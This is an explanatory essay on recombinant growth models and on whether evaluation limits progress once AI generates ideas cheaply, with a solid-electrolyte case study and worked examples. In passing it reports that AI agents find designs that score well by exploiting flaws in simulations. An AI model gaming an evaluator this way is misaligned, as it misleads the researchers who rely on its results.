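# Recombinant innovation when AI generates ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them

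## From a proposed idea to a used one

Recombinant innovation means making new ideas by combining existing ones. The printing press, for instance, combined movable type with the kind of screw press that winemakers already had. When ideas made this way drive economic growth, economists call it recombinant growth. A hundred existing ideas form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Martin Weitzman, who built a growth theory on recombination in the 1990s, thought the final limit on growth might be people's capacity to turn ideas into usable form, since possible ideas would always be plentiful.

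Generation means producing candidate ideas, such as hypotheses, designs, proofs or programs. It used to take skilled people a lot of time, but AI systems now do it in bulk for very little money. Evaluation is all the work of finding out whether a candidate is worth using, and in many fields it remains slow and expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that without deep changes to how science manages its resources, automated ideation will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". The forecast is plausible, but it treats several quite different kinds of work as one.

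### One battery material

The search for a solid electrolyte is a good example. An electrolyte carries ions between a battery's two electrodes. It is usually a liquid, but battery makers would like a solid one that is safe, cheap and conducts ions well. In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, searched for candidates by computer and then made some in a furnace.

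The researchers first picked 54 elements and a substitution rule. A program then swapped those elements into crystal structures that chemists had already recorded, matching electric charges. This very literal form of recombination produced 32,598,079 candidates. Chen and colleagues call generating a billion candidates "relatively trivial", but add that evaluating that many still takes serious computing. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026) starts with a pool about 1,200 times as large as theirs.

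Selection means choosing which candidates deserve an expensive test. Software did nearly all of it here, running the fastest calculations first. Machine-learning models estimated which crystals would be stable, leaving 589,609. More models removed materials that would conduct electrons or break down at battery voltages. Slower, physics-based simulations then cut the field to 147, and a last set of filters removed anything too stiff, too dense or too dependent on expensive elements. Twenty-three candidates remained, 18 of them with compositions that nobody had reported. The screening took less than 80 hours on about a thousand rented virtual machines. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the filters would also have rejected most known solid electrolytes, even though those materials work.

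Testing means learning a candidate's value by trying it, in an experiment, a trial or a computation. The simulations were already tests of a sort, each checking one property to filter candidates for the next, more demanding test. Chemists then tried to make four compounds: three from the final list, and a predicted new form of a compound already in the literature. They ground the salts together by hand in a box filled with argon, pressed the powder into pellets, sealed it in quartz, heated it for five hours and examined the result with X-rays. Three of the four recipes produced the same known material instead of the predicted compounds. The fourth matched its predicted structure, but its measured conductivity at 100 °C was about 0.002 millisiemens per centimetre. The simulation had predicted 0.12 at room temperature, more than fifty times higher, even though heat should have increased the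 measured value. Four compounds are too few for a success rate, and the researchers still think the family is worth developing, but the 80 hours of computing clearly had not settled whether the candidates could be made or would perform as predicted.

AI agents can now run the early steps with less help. In *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026), an agent generated 500 hypothetical lithium compounds and narrowed them down to two promising ones that were new to the literature. The conductivities it computed are good enough for ranking candidates but not precise enough to compare with laboratory results. Such a run produces a ranked list of candidates that still have to be synthesized.

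Verification means establishing that a stated result is correct. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) recounts how General Motors was close to investing in the start-up Envia when it found that it could not reproduce Envia's claimed results. Writers often use the word more loosely. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, applies it to laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes checking a reported result, as General Motors did, from trying out a new idea.

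Adoption comes next, and for batteries it takes the longest. A material must first pass qualification, which the Volta Foundation's *Defining Materials Qualification Pathways in the Battery Industry* (2026) defines as demonstrated readiness for commercial use in a particular cell or product. Cell makers have to show that they can manufacture at scale, carmakers run their own qualification tests, and the law sets safety requirements. Frith and colleagues put the minimum investment at $10,000 to $100,000 for a project at the earliest stage and $1 billion to $10 billion for one reaching mass production, about a hundred thousand times as much. These figures are rough, but a late failure is clearly far more expensive than an early one.

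Feedback latency, the time between acting on an idea and learning whether it worked, matters as much as money here. According to *Why making lighter and better batteries takes time*, from the Norwegian institute SINTEF, researchers in Trondheim charge and discharge small test cells up to a thousand times before opening them to see what went wrong. One SINTEF researcher estimates that a new concept takes ten years to reach the market. Part of this delay is hard to shorten. If one cycle takes three hours, a thousand cycles take about four months, however capable the system that proposed the chemistry. Running more cells in parallel produces more results, but each result still takes four months.

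### What ten times as many ideas would buy

Suppose a research group proposes 100 ideas a year and has the people, equipment and computing to test 50 of them properly. Its evaluation capacity is 50 ideas a year. One tested idea in 20 works, so the group averages 2.5 successes a year. The group then starts using an AI system that proposes ten times as many ideas of the same quality.

| | Proposed | Tested | Tested ideas that work | Successes |
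|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 1 in 20 | 2.5 |
| Ten times the ideas, picked at random | 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 20 | 2.5 |
| Ten times the ideas, better picked | 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 5 | 10 |

The value of generating more ideas depends on how well the group can choose among them. If it picks at random, the extra 900 proposals add nothing. Only about five of the original 100 ideas work, so even a perfect chooser could not have had more than about five successes. About 50 of the thousand work, so a decent chooser could reach ten.

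The example makes some generous assumptions. If the machine's ideas were half as good on average, random picking would give 1.25 successes, fewer than before. The example also counts every success as equal, but real innovations differ in value. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the aim in product development is to find the few best ideas. One exceptional idea can be worth more than dozens of ordinary ones. A bigger pool probably has a better best idea, but someone still has to do the work of reading a thousand proposals and recognizing it.

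### Weak links and the vocabulary of growth

Economists summarize all of this in an idea production function, the equation in a growth model that relates research inputs and existing knowledge to the flow of new ideas. For the group that picks proposals at random, that flow is the number of proposals or the number of test slots, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the success rate. In such equations, existing knowledge provides more material to combine, but it also adds to the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher must learn before reaching the frontier of a field.

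The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. In the random-picking case it is zero, because beyond 50 proposals more ideas cannot make up for a missing test. If it were very high, a group with enough ideas would need almost no tests. The dividing line is one, below which every input is essential.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the production of ideas as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, which they call weak links. Even an infinite amount of some tasks yields only finite output, because the scarce tasks limit the total. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had available in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, partly because a person must still decide which hypothesis to test.

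How weak the evaluation link is remains an empirical question, and the answer may change, because better selection lets plentiful ideas partly substitute for scarce tests. The strength of this link matters most for automated research, in which AI systems do most of the proposing, running and writing up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and raises the possibility that people will shift towards verifying that the experiments were sound. If that checking is a weak link, it affects takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI capability, or the economy it drives, accelerates once AI does much of the research.

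### Four limits that look like one

People who say that evaluation is the bottleneck may be referring to any of four scarcities, which call for different remedies.

Physical tests need materials, machines and often living things. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, split biomedical research into nine tasks and class one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They project that future AI could speed up mental tasks by as much as 100 times and physical ones by as much as 25, though the eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that experiments would speed up that much. Robots help speed up physical tests, but they help less when a test needs a patient to volunteer or a slot at a particle accelerator.

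Testing a new way to train AI models requires processors rather than a laboratory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says this need for computing power could slow AI progress, but calls the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models. If researchers must run larger experiments as models grow, the supply of chips will determine how quickly they can make progress.

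Even when a test costs nothing, experts have limited attention for reading the proposals and making sense of the results. Too many proposals can make their choices worse. De Freitas and colleagues describe how overloaded evaluators fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting whatever reads smoothly, and favour highly novel ideas less. AI-written proposals nearly always read smoothly. In the example of the research group, a thousand proposals might therefore push the success rate of the chosen 50 below one in 20.

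An AI system could judge a trial protocol as well as an ethics board does and still have no authority to approve the trial. Hebenstreit and colleagues list ethics approval and permits as a separate task, and even in their most advanced scenario a human gives the final sign-off. People who describe a "human bottleneck" tend to treat this authority and expert attention as the same thing, but hiring more experts or building better AI reviewers does not by itself change who can approve a trial. Some of the delay is also deliberate, because it is part of oversight, which is people's ability to know what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it. Oversight can be poor even when a result is correct, if nobody knows what else the system did while producing it.

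### Cheap checks and dear ones

The difficulty of evaluating an idea varies enormously by field. At one end is formal proof checking, in which a program such as Lean confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search a computer can often check a candidate with negligible effort as soon as it appears, whereas a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) links AI's fastest advances in discovery, which have come in code, mathematics and similar areas, to the easy, automatic checks available there. It adds that a really new concept may have a value that no existing measure can detect, in which case faster checking would not help.

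Some of these costs fall over time and others rise. Tomašev and colleagues note that the price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. They argue that simulation only partly avoids these costs, because simulations are approximations and AI agents are good at finding designs that score well by exploiting their flaws. They therefore recommend using simulations to filter designs before real tests. Solid electrolytes are an example. Two years after the search through 32 million candidates, *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) still lists slow experimental iteration among the field's main constraints.

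In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that the sample may contain too many frequent AI users. A growing backlog is what one would expect if evaluation remains the bottleneck. But machines might also take over evaluation, or people under pressure might skip it and use ideas that nobody has properly checked. When does easier idea generation make evaluation the bottleneck, and does evaluation then remain the bottleneck, get automated or get skipped?

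## Growth models in which new ideas are combinations of old ones

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of the whole economy around the idea that evaluation might limit progress. One of his examples was Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found one that worked. Thinking of materials was easy, and most of the effort went into testing them.

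### Weitzman's seed ideas

The model starts with a stock of useful ideas, A, which form C₂(A) = A(A − 1)/2 pairs. Some of those pairs already existed in the previous period, so the fresh supply consists only of pairs that include a newly found idea. These are the seed ideas, and their number is

H(t) = C₂(A(t)) − C₂(A(t − 1)).

Let J be the resources that the economy spends on research in that period, so that each seed gets J/H. The chance that a seed becomes a useful idea is π(J/H). This chance is zero without spending, rises as spending rises (each extra dollar adding no more than the one before), and never exceeds one. Privileggi and Ramello (2008), in *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth*, write the flow of useful ideas as

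ΔA = H × π(J/H),

which is the number of seeds times the share of them that succeed.

Growth speeds up as long as every new pair of ideas can be investigated. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, where 1 percent of pairs succeed. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 useful ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 new pairs. There are 1.6 million new pairs in period 5 and 153 million in period 6. At $1 million per pair, investigating all the new pairs would cost less than a tenth of US GDP in 2020 for period 5, but more than seven times that GDP for period 6.

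From then on the supply of pairs stops mattering. When H is huge, J/H is tiny, and π(J/H) is then approximately π′(0) × J/H, where π′(0) is the chance of success per dollar for the first money spent on a seed. H cancels out:

ΔA ≈ H × π′(0) × J/H = π′(0) × J.

The flow of useful ideas now depends only on research spending and the expected cost of a useful idea, 1/π′(0). In the essay's example that cost is $100 million, because investigating a hundred pairs at $1 million each yields one success. An AI system that proposed ten times as many pairs would not change the flow, but one that halved the cost of investigating a pair, or picked pairs twice as likely to work, would double it.

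Real tests have a minimum cost, since a chemist learns little from a tenth of a furnace run. The approximation ignores this. Taken literally, it implies that researchers spread their budget over every seed, spending a few cents on each. The conclusion still holds if they instead pay the full price for as many tests as they can afford and ignore the other seeds, because their successes remain proportional to their budget.

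### What counts as processing

Weitzman calls the costly step "processing". It covers everything between thinking of a combination and having an idea people can use, so it includes the development work that makes a promising idea practical as well as evaluation. The model has a single cost for the whole step, so it cannot show whether evaluation or development is holding an economy back.

Processing is also something that money can buy. Privileggi and Ramello describe J as physical resources. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model with J as a share s of total output, which capital and labour produce together. Nothing in the research budget has to pay for a particular kind of person. Useful ideas make workers more productive, the extra output pays for more research, and in the long run ideas, capital and output all grow at the same constant rate:

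g = F(sₖ, s × L × π′(0)).

F is the production function, which relates output to capital and to labour multiplied by knowledge. L is the number of workers, sₖ is the share of output that goes into new capital, and s is the share that goes into research. The number of possible combinations does not appear in the equation. If F takes a standard form in which capital earns a third of income, halving the cost of a useful idea would multiply the long-run growth rate by about 1.6.

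If processing instead needed a fixed number of expert hours, J would stay constant and the economy would gain the same number of useful ideas every year, so the growth rate would fall as the stock of ideas grew. Weitzman's steady growth therefore requires evaluation capacity to grow along with the economy. That seems reasonable to assume for furnaces and processors but doubtful for the attention of senior scientists.

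Tsur and Zemel solve for the optimal level of research spending, whereas Weitzman had assumed a fixed share. They find that a constant share is optimal in the long run, but only for economies that can sustain growth. An economy that starts with too little capital eventually stagnates.

Steady growth also depends on the success rate not falling. If ideas become harder to combine as they get more complex, growth in Weitzman's model can stop. If they become easier to combine, perhaps because AI finds the promising pairs, growth can in principle become infinite. The model allows both cases but doesn't establish which is more likely.

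### The best of many draws

Weitzman counts useful ideas, but the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) therefore follows only the best idea found so far. He treats every combination as a recipe whose productivity is an independent random draw. K is the number of recipes that people have evaluated, and Z is the productivity of the best of them.

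To find out how Z rises with K, let T(x) be the tail probability, meaning the chance that a single draw is higher than x. Jones looks at the product K × T(Z) and asks how likely it is to be at least some number m. That happens when T(Z) is at least m/K, or in other words when Z is no higher than the level x at which T(x) = m/K. The best draw is no higher than x only if all K draws are no higher than x. Each draw meets that condition with probability 1 − m/K, so for all K of them the probability is

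(1 − m/K)^K,

which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. K and Z both keep rising, but the product K × T(Z) settles into a fixed distribution with an average of one.

After K evaluations, the chance that the next recipe beats the best so far is roughly 1/K. Jones compares this with temperature records. If the weather has no trend, the chance that today is the hottest of a thousand days is one in a thousand. The argument works for any continuous distribution. The distribution's shape matters only in the next step, when one solves T(Z) ≈ 1/K for Z.

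### Thick tails and thin tails

Samuel Kortum proposed a growth model of this kind in 1997. As Jones restates it, Kortum assumed a thick-tailed Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is T(x) = x^(−β), so very good recipes are rare but not extremely rare. The best of K evaluated recipes then has productivity Z ≈ K^(1/β). If β is 2 and K grows 4 percent a year, productivity grows 2 percent a year indefinitely. On average, each improvement is a constant percentage better than the previous best.

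With thin tails, growth in Z slows toward zero. For an exponential distribution with parameter 1, T(x) = e^(−x), so Z is about ln K. If K grows 4 percent a year, Z gains about 0.04 a year. After a million evaluations, Z is about 13.8, so a gain of 0.04 is growth of 0.29 percent. A century later, Z is about 17.8 and growth has fallen to 0.22 percent. Evaluating ten times as many recipes adds 2.3 to Z, whether the increase is from ten to a hundred or from one billion to ten billion.

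Jones's main result is that combinations can make up for the thin tail. If each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or left out, there are K = 2^N recipes. The logarithm of K is then about 0.69 × N, so Z rises in proportion to N. If N grows 2 percent a year, so does Z.

| Distribution of productivity | Best of K draws rises with | If K grows 4% a year | If K = 2^N and N grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
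| Pareto, β = 2 | √K | Z grows 2% a year | Growth explodes |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | Growth falls towards zero | Growth keeps accelerating |
| Exponential | ln K | Growth falls towards zero | Z grows 2% a year |
| Normal | √(ln K) | Growth falls towards zero | Z grows 1% a year |
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | Growth falls towards zero | Growth falls towards zero |

Jones was uncomfortable with assuming a Pareto tail just to get steady growth. His alternative also needs a particular kind of tail, neither too thick nor too thin, but common distributions such as the normal qualify.

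### Recipes that nobody could try

K counts the recipes that people have evaluated, so N is the number of ingredients for which they have evaluated every possible combination. This is a far stronger condition than knowing about the ingredients. One hundred ingredients make about 1.3 × 10^30 recipes. Going through them all at the speed of Microsoft's computer search for battery materials would take about 3.5 × 10^20 years, and adding one more ingredient would double the work.

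In the full model, R researchers add αR^λN^φ ingredients a year. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, and φ for earlier work making later work easier or harder. In the long run, the number of ingredients N grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the population growth rate. A lecture slide by Jones (2023) gives the simplest version, in which each researcher can evaluate α new ingredients each period. Although α is constant, the number of recipes to evaluate doubles with every ingredient added.

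Jones raises this objection and gives several answers. One is that only good ideas take time to evaluate. When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations about the huge number of possible combinations at an early seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Jones argues that researchers can quickly throw out such combinations, much as chess grandmasters find strong moves without studying every line of play. He also points out that in the simplest version of his model, the number of recipes that beat the current best rises only in proportion to the number of researchers, so if researchers spend time only on those recipes, each researcher's workload stays the same.

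The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work in similar terms. He wrote, in a passage Jones quotes, that "the sterile combinations do not even present themselves to the mind" of the inventor.

Most combinations may well be useless, as Akerlof's remark suggests, but that doesn't mean people can easily recognize the useless ones. Chicken ice cream is an easy case because everyone knows what both ingredients taste like, but the battery chemists needed a furnace to find out that most of their recipes failed. Chess is also an easier case, since its rules are fixed and known and players can learn from centuries of recorded games.

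The fast sorting that Jones appeals to also depends on similar recipes tending to have similar value, which his model leaves out. Researchers could not spend even one second on each of 10^30 recipes, so they would have to reject whole families of recipes without looking at the members. But Jones assumes independent draws, so knowing about one recipe reveals nothing about similar ones. He leaves correlated draws to future work and expects his result to survive if the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less similar. Perhaps it would.

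His other main answer comes from patent data. In Kortum's model a constant flow of improvements is enough for steady growth, because each one is large. With thin tails each improvement is small, so steady growth requires more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which seemed to favour Kortum's model. By 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Changes in patent law could explain part of the rise, so Jones also looks at a measure of breakthrough patents based on their text. That measure increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but it collapsed during the Second World War and changed little from 1950 to 1980.

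The patent figures are decent evidence that improvements have become more numerous and probably smaller, but much weaker evidence that anyone found them by evaluating 2^N recipes, because patent offices don't record combinations that nobody tried.

Jones also suggests that research teams may have grown because evaluating the best recipes now takes more people. If so, φ would be negative, and each new ingredient would need more researchers than the last. Jones thus concedes part of the objection, although his model can accommodate it as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

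### If evaluation grows only exponentially

Jones's model assumes that sorting through combinations uses no resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if exploring them did use real resources, progress in the model would slow down, because resources grow exponentially at best while the number of recipes to explore grows faster.

Under the exponential distribution, Z grows 2 percent a year only if ln K does too, meaning that ln K doubles every 35 years. Doubling the logarithm of a number squares the number, so an economy that had evaluated a million recipes would need to have evaluated a trillion after 35 years and 10^24 after 70. An economy may well be able to run a trillion cheap computer tests, but not a trillion clinical trials.

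Faster machines help little with exhaustive search. A system that could evaluate a million times as many recipes would cover only 20 more ingredients, because 2^20 is about a million. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe. Larger gains have to come from skipping combinations, so AI systems that predict where to search matter more here than ones that only search faster. But a filter that discards 99 percent of recipes without losing any good ones is equivalent to a hundred times as many draws, which adds 4.6 to Z only once, so the filters would have to keep improving to keep growth from fading.

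### Models that charge for validation

Some recent models include the cost of evaluation explicitly. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, subtracts it from the growth of knowledge. With S for the stock of knowledge and G for the combined contribution of researchers and AI, his equation is

dS/dt = G × S^φ − κ × S^θ.

The first term is the production of new knowledge, where φ measures how much existing knowledge helps. The second is the burden of validation, including screening, peer review, prototypes and regulatory compliance. The parameter κ sets the size of this burden, and θ sets how quickly it rises as knowledge accumulates.

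If θ is larger than φ, validation costs eventually catch up with production and growth stops at S = (G/κ)^(1/(θ − φ)). Better AI raises this level but does not prevent the stop. With φ at 0.5 and θ at 1, for example, doubling G would give the economy four times as much knowledge before it stagnated. Tritsaris also says that knowledge explodes in finite time if φ is larger than θ. This seems to be a mistake, since an explosion requires φ above one and he restricts it to one or less. Within his range, the best possible outcome is steady exponential growth.

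The halt comes almost entirely from the exponents, which Tritsaris chooses for a simple form. The validation cost also depends on the total stock of knowledge, regardless of the number of new candidates. If researchers stopped proposing ideas, the cost would continue and the stock of knowledge would gradually shrink. Weitzman's version, in which evaluation uses up part of a budget, is easier to connect with an actual laboratory.

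In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), human time is the scarce input. Only the share of AI agents' work that people can verify adds to the economy's effective capacity. The economy cannot expand verification simply by devoting more output to it, as it can with the processing of ideas in Weitzman's model.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but lead to bigger advances when they work. AI makes them easier, but it also helps competitors, which shortens a successful firm's monopoly. Under some conditions, automating more research tasks first encourages firms to attempt more radical combinations and then, past a threshold, pushes them back towards incremental ones. The model has no separate validation cost, so if AI produced many small innovations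 and few large ones, that would not prove that testing was the bottleneck.

### Different models of the same steady growth

The models of Weitzman, Kortum and Jones all explain roughly constant exponential growth, so the past century of steady growth in income per person cannot show which is right. But they predict very different outcomes if evaluation suddenly became ten times cheaper. The figures below follow from the equations above, with growth starting at 2 percent in Weitzman's model, a Pareto parameter of 2 in Kortum's and a φ of zero in Jones's.

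| Model | Lasting effect of evaluation that is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|
| Weitzman | Growth rises from 2% to about 9% a year and stays there |
| Kortum, thick tail | Productivity ends up 3.2 times as high, then grows at its old rate |
| Exponential tail, K growing steadily | Z gains 2.3 once, and growth still fades |
| Jones, ten times as many ingredients per researcher | Productivity ends up ten times as high, then grows at its old rate |

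The last row is generous, because ten times as many recipes would amount to only about three more ingredients.

Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress. If it does, a laboratory could evaluate every candidate perfectly and still run short of good ones. Growth theory cannot be used to determine how often such crowding out happens, or how much better the best of a thousand tested compounds tends to be than the best of a hundred. Both are questions about particular fields, and the answers may well differ between batteries and software.

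## Models in which tests and human checks are scarce

In Jones's growth model, researchers can sort through every possible recipe at no cost. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) instead models a single search by one innovator, who pays for every test and uses predictions to decide what to test next.

### Working down a ranked list

Agrawal and colleagues' main example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. As with Jones's recipes, N chemical building blocks give 2^N possible molecules. A predictive model, which could be an AI system, a scientific theory or a chemist's intuition, assigns each molecule a probability q of working. The first success ends the search and earns a prize, which they set at 1. Each test costs a fraction c of the prize.

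The best strategy is simple. The innovator ranks the molecules by q, tests them in order, and gives up on reaching one whose q is below c, because that test would cost more than it could be expected to earn. If k molecules are worth testing, the chance that all of them fail is

S(k) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₖ),

and the chance of success is 1 − S(k). The innovator pays for a test only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the average number of tests is

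D = 1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(k − 1).

The expected profit is the chance of success minus c × D.

Suppose a test costs a tenth of the prize and there are five candidates, with chances of 20, 15, 12, 10 and 8 percent. The first four are worth testing. The chance that they all fail is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.90, or 54 percent, so the search succeeds 46 percent of the time. The search takes 1 + 0.80 + 0.68 + 0.60 = 3.1 tests on average. These cost 0.31 of the prize, leaving an expected profit of 0.15 of the prize.

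Now suppose an AI system distinguishes better between the same five candidates. Their chances of success still add up to 65 percent, but are now 40, 15, 5, 3 and 2 percent. Only two are worth testing, and the innovator succeeds slightly more often with about half as many tests. The table adds a second pool of 13 candidates, in which better predictions increase the number of tests.

| Candidates | Chances of success | Worth testing | Average tests | Search succeeds | Expected profit |
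|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, rough predictions | 20, 15, 12, 10, 8% | 4 | 3.1 | 46% | 0.15 |
| Five, sharper predictions | 40, 15, 5, 3, 2% | 2 | 1.6 | 49% | 0.33 |
| Thirteen, rough predictions | 12%, then twelve at 8% | 1 | 1.0 | 12% | 0.02 |
| Thirteen, sharper predictions | 30, 25, 20, 15, 11%, then eight under 1% | 5 | 3.0 | 68% | 0.38 |

Agrawal and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that better predictions can either rule out more candidates or make more of them worth testing. A laboratory whose queue of tests grows after it adopts AI may therefore have better ideas, rather than just more of them.

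All of this assumes the probabilities are right. If the software reports 40 percent for the best of the five candidates when the true figure is still 20, and is similarly wrong about the others, the innovator stops after two tests and succeeds 32 percent of the time instead of 46. Expected profit barely changes, falling from 0.15 to 0.14, so a company watching its profits might not notice that it was missing almost a third of its discoveries.

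The basic model also assumes that a positive test is conclusive. In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues allow for positives that later turn out to be false and lose money. Suppose one positive in five is false and costs twice the prize. A positive result is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 of the prize on average, and the lowest chance worth testing rises from 10 to 25 percent. With the rough predictions, none of the five candidates would be worth testing, so unreliable tests can stop a search that reliable ones would have justified.

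When prizes differ, the innovator should give long shots higher priority. Suppose one candidate has a 10 percent chance of winning 10 and another has a 50 percent chance of winning 2. Both have an expected value of 1, but the innovator should test the long shot first because winning 10 would make the other test unnecessary. An innovator may also test an unpromising candidate because the result would improve later predictions.

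Tests in this model are expensive, but the innovator can buy any number at the same price, much as Weitzman's economy can buy more processing. A laboratory with only 50 slots a year has to add the value of whatever else it could have tested to the price of each test, so it should reject some candidates that the simple rule would accept.

### One at a time or all at once

An innovator who tests one molecule at a time can stop at the first success, but one who starts several tests together has to pay for all of them. With the rough predictions for the five candidates, the second innovator should start only two tests, because a third would add just 0.68 × 0.12 = 0.08 to the chance of success and cost 0.10. The search then succeeds 32 percent of the time, for an expected profit of 0.12, compared with 0.15 when testing one molecule at a time.

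Testing in parallel is faster, but at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, it would be the better choice for this short list only if each test took nearly nine years. Now suppose there are hundreds of candidates with a 2 percent chance each, and a test costs a thousandth of the prize. Testing them one by one would take 50 tests on average. Testing 149 at once gives a 95 percent chance of success in the time one test takes, and is more profitable whenever a test takes longer than about two weeks. Battery researchers who need four months to cycle a cell therefore have good reason to test many cells at once.

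Faster tests help an innovator more when the tests are run in sequence than in parallel, because the time saved adds up over the series. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect two stable arrangements: slow tests in parallel and fast tests in sequence. Better predictions favour fast tests in sequence by shortening the list of candidates to test, but a laboratory can benefit from this only if it pays for faster equipment and reorganizes its work. If it does neither, much of the gain from AI may be lost.

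They think private laboratories may invest too little, because other researchers also benefit from the data and from seeing a method succeed. Governments have begun to subsidize "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system picks an experiment, a robot runs it, and the result updates the next prediction. Canada made a large grant for chemistry done this way in April 2023. The argument for subsidies is reasonable, but the model does not estimate the value of faster testing in any actual field.

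### Four stages multiplied together

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, extend the analysis from one search to science as a whole. New knowledge per period is

ΔA = ω × A × R, where ω = α × β × γ × δ.

A is the stock of existing ideas, R is the number of scientists and ω is scientific productivity. The four factors of ω measure how well a team does at successive stages of research. For a drug, these stages are finding a question (α), finding an idea that narrows the search (β), designing molecules likely to pass a test (γ), and running the tests (δ).

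AI can help at any stage, including the question stage. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who used an algorithm to alter mugshots so that a judge would be more likely to release the defendant. People then compared the original and altered pictures and named the differences. The two that stood out were how well-groomed and how full-faced the defendant looked. The first was easy to guess, but people looking through thousands of real mugshots would probably have missed the second.

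In the idea stage, a set of A ideas can form 2^A − 1 combinations, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team can search only about 0.69 × A of them. With 100 ideas, the team searches 69 of 1.3 × 10^30 combinations. They chose this limit because it makes new ideas proportional to old ones and so keeps growth steady. It avoids the impossible workload in Jones's model but leaves open how researchers find the right 69.

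Agrawal and colleagues multiply the stages together, so in their formula a tenfold gain in questions fully makes up for testing that is ten times slower. A bottleneck at any stage can still lower productivity, as they write. The elasticity of substitution between stages is one in their formula and below one in the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti.

The formula looks more like a weak-link model once we account for the upper limits on its variables. α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, and γ is the chance that a test succeeds, so neither can exceed one. β also comes from a probability, which the formula approximates by assuming it is small. Only δ, the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time, has no such limit. If one test in 20 works today, perfect designs would multiply output by at most 20. Any further gain from a scientist's work on a given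 question would have to come from running more tests.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgment will remain essential at some stages for about ten years, but their own evidence makes this look uncertain. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Leading AI models scored about 9 percent on it in early 2024 and 87.5 percent by the end of that year. On a harder version, they reached 54 percent by January 2026, compared with 60 percent for an individual human. Agrawal and colleagues still predict a lasting gap between AI and humans across the full range of scientific judgment, which puzzle scores can neither confirm nor rule out.

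### When AI helps rivals too

A firm that can afford plenty of tests may still choose unambitious projects. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas but shortens the monopoly that rewards success, which lasts until the next innovation. If the monopolist's yearly profit is Π, the interest rate is r and new innovations arrive at a rate of H a year, the monopoly is worth

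V = Π / (r + H).

With r at 5 percent and 0.2 innovations a year, that amount is four years' profit. If AI raises the rate to 0.45 innovations a year, the amount falls to two years' profit.

This seems to explain why firms would retreat to small improvements, but faster replacement is not enough by itself. It reduces the reward for a modest innovation by the same proportion as the reward for a radical one, so it gives firms no reason to prefer either. The result depends on a further assumption, that a distant combination opens up more opportunities for other firms and therefore attracts more rivals. Firms keep increasing the distance until

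h = s + (u/e) × H/(r + H).

Here h is the proportional gain in knowledge from going slightly further, s is the proportional fall in the rate of success, u is the proportional rise in opportunities for others, and e is how quickly crowding reduces each firm's success. AI lowers s, which encourages firms to go further, but it also raises H, which means that opening up opportunities for rivals harms a firm more. If u is zero, the last term disappears and more automation always leads to more distant combinations.

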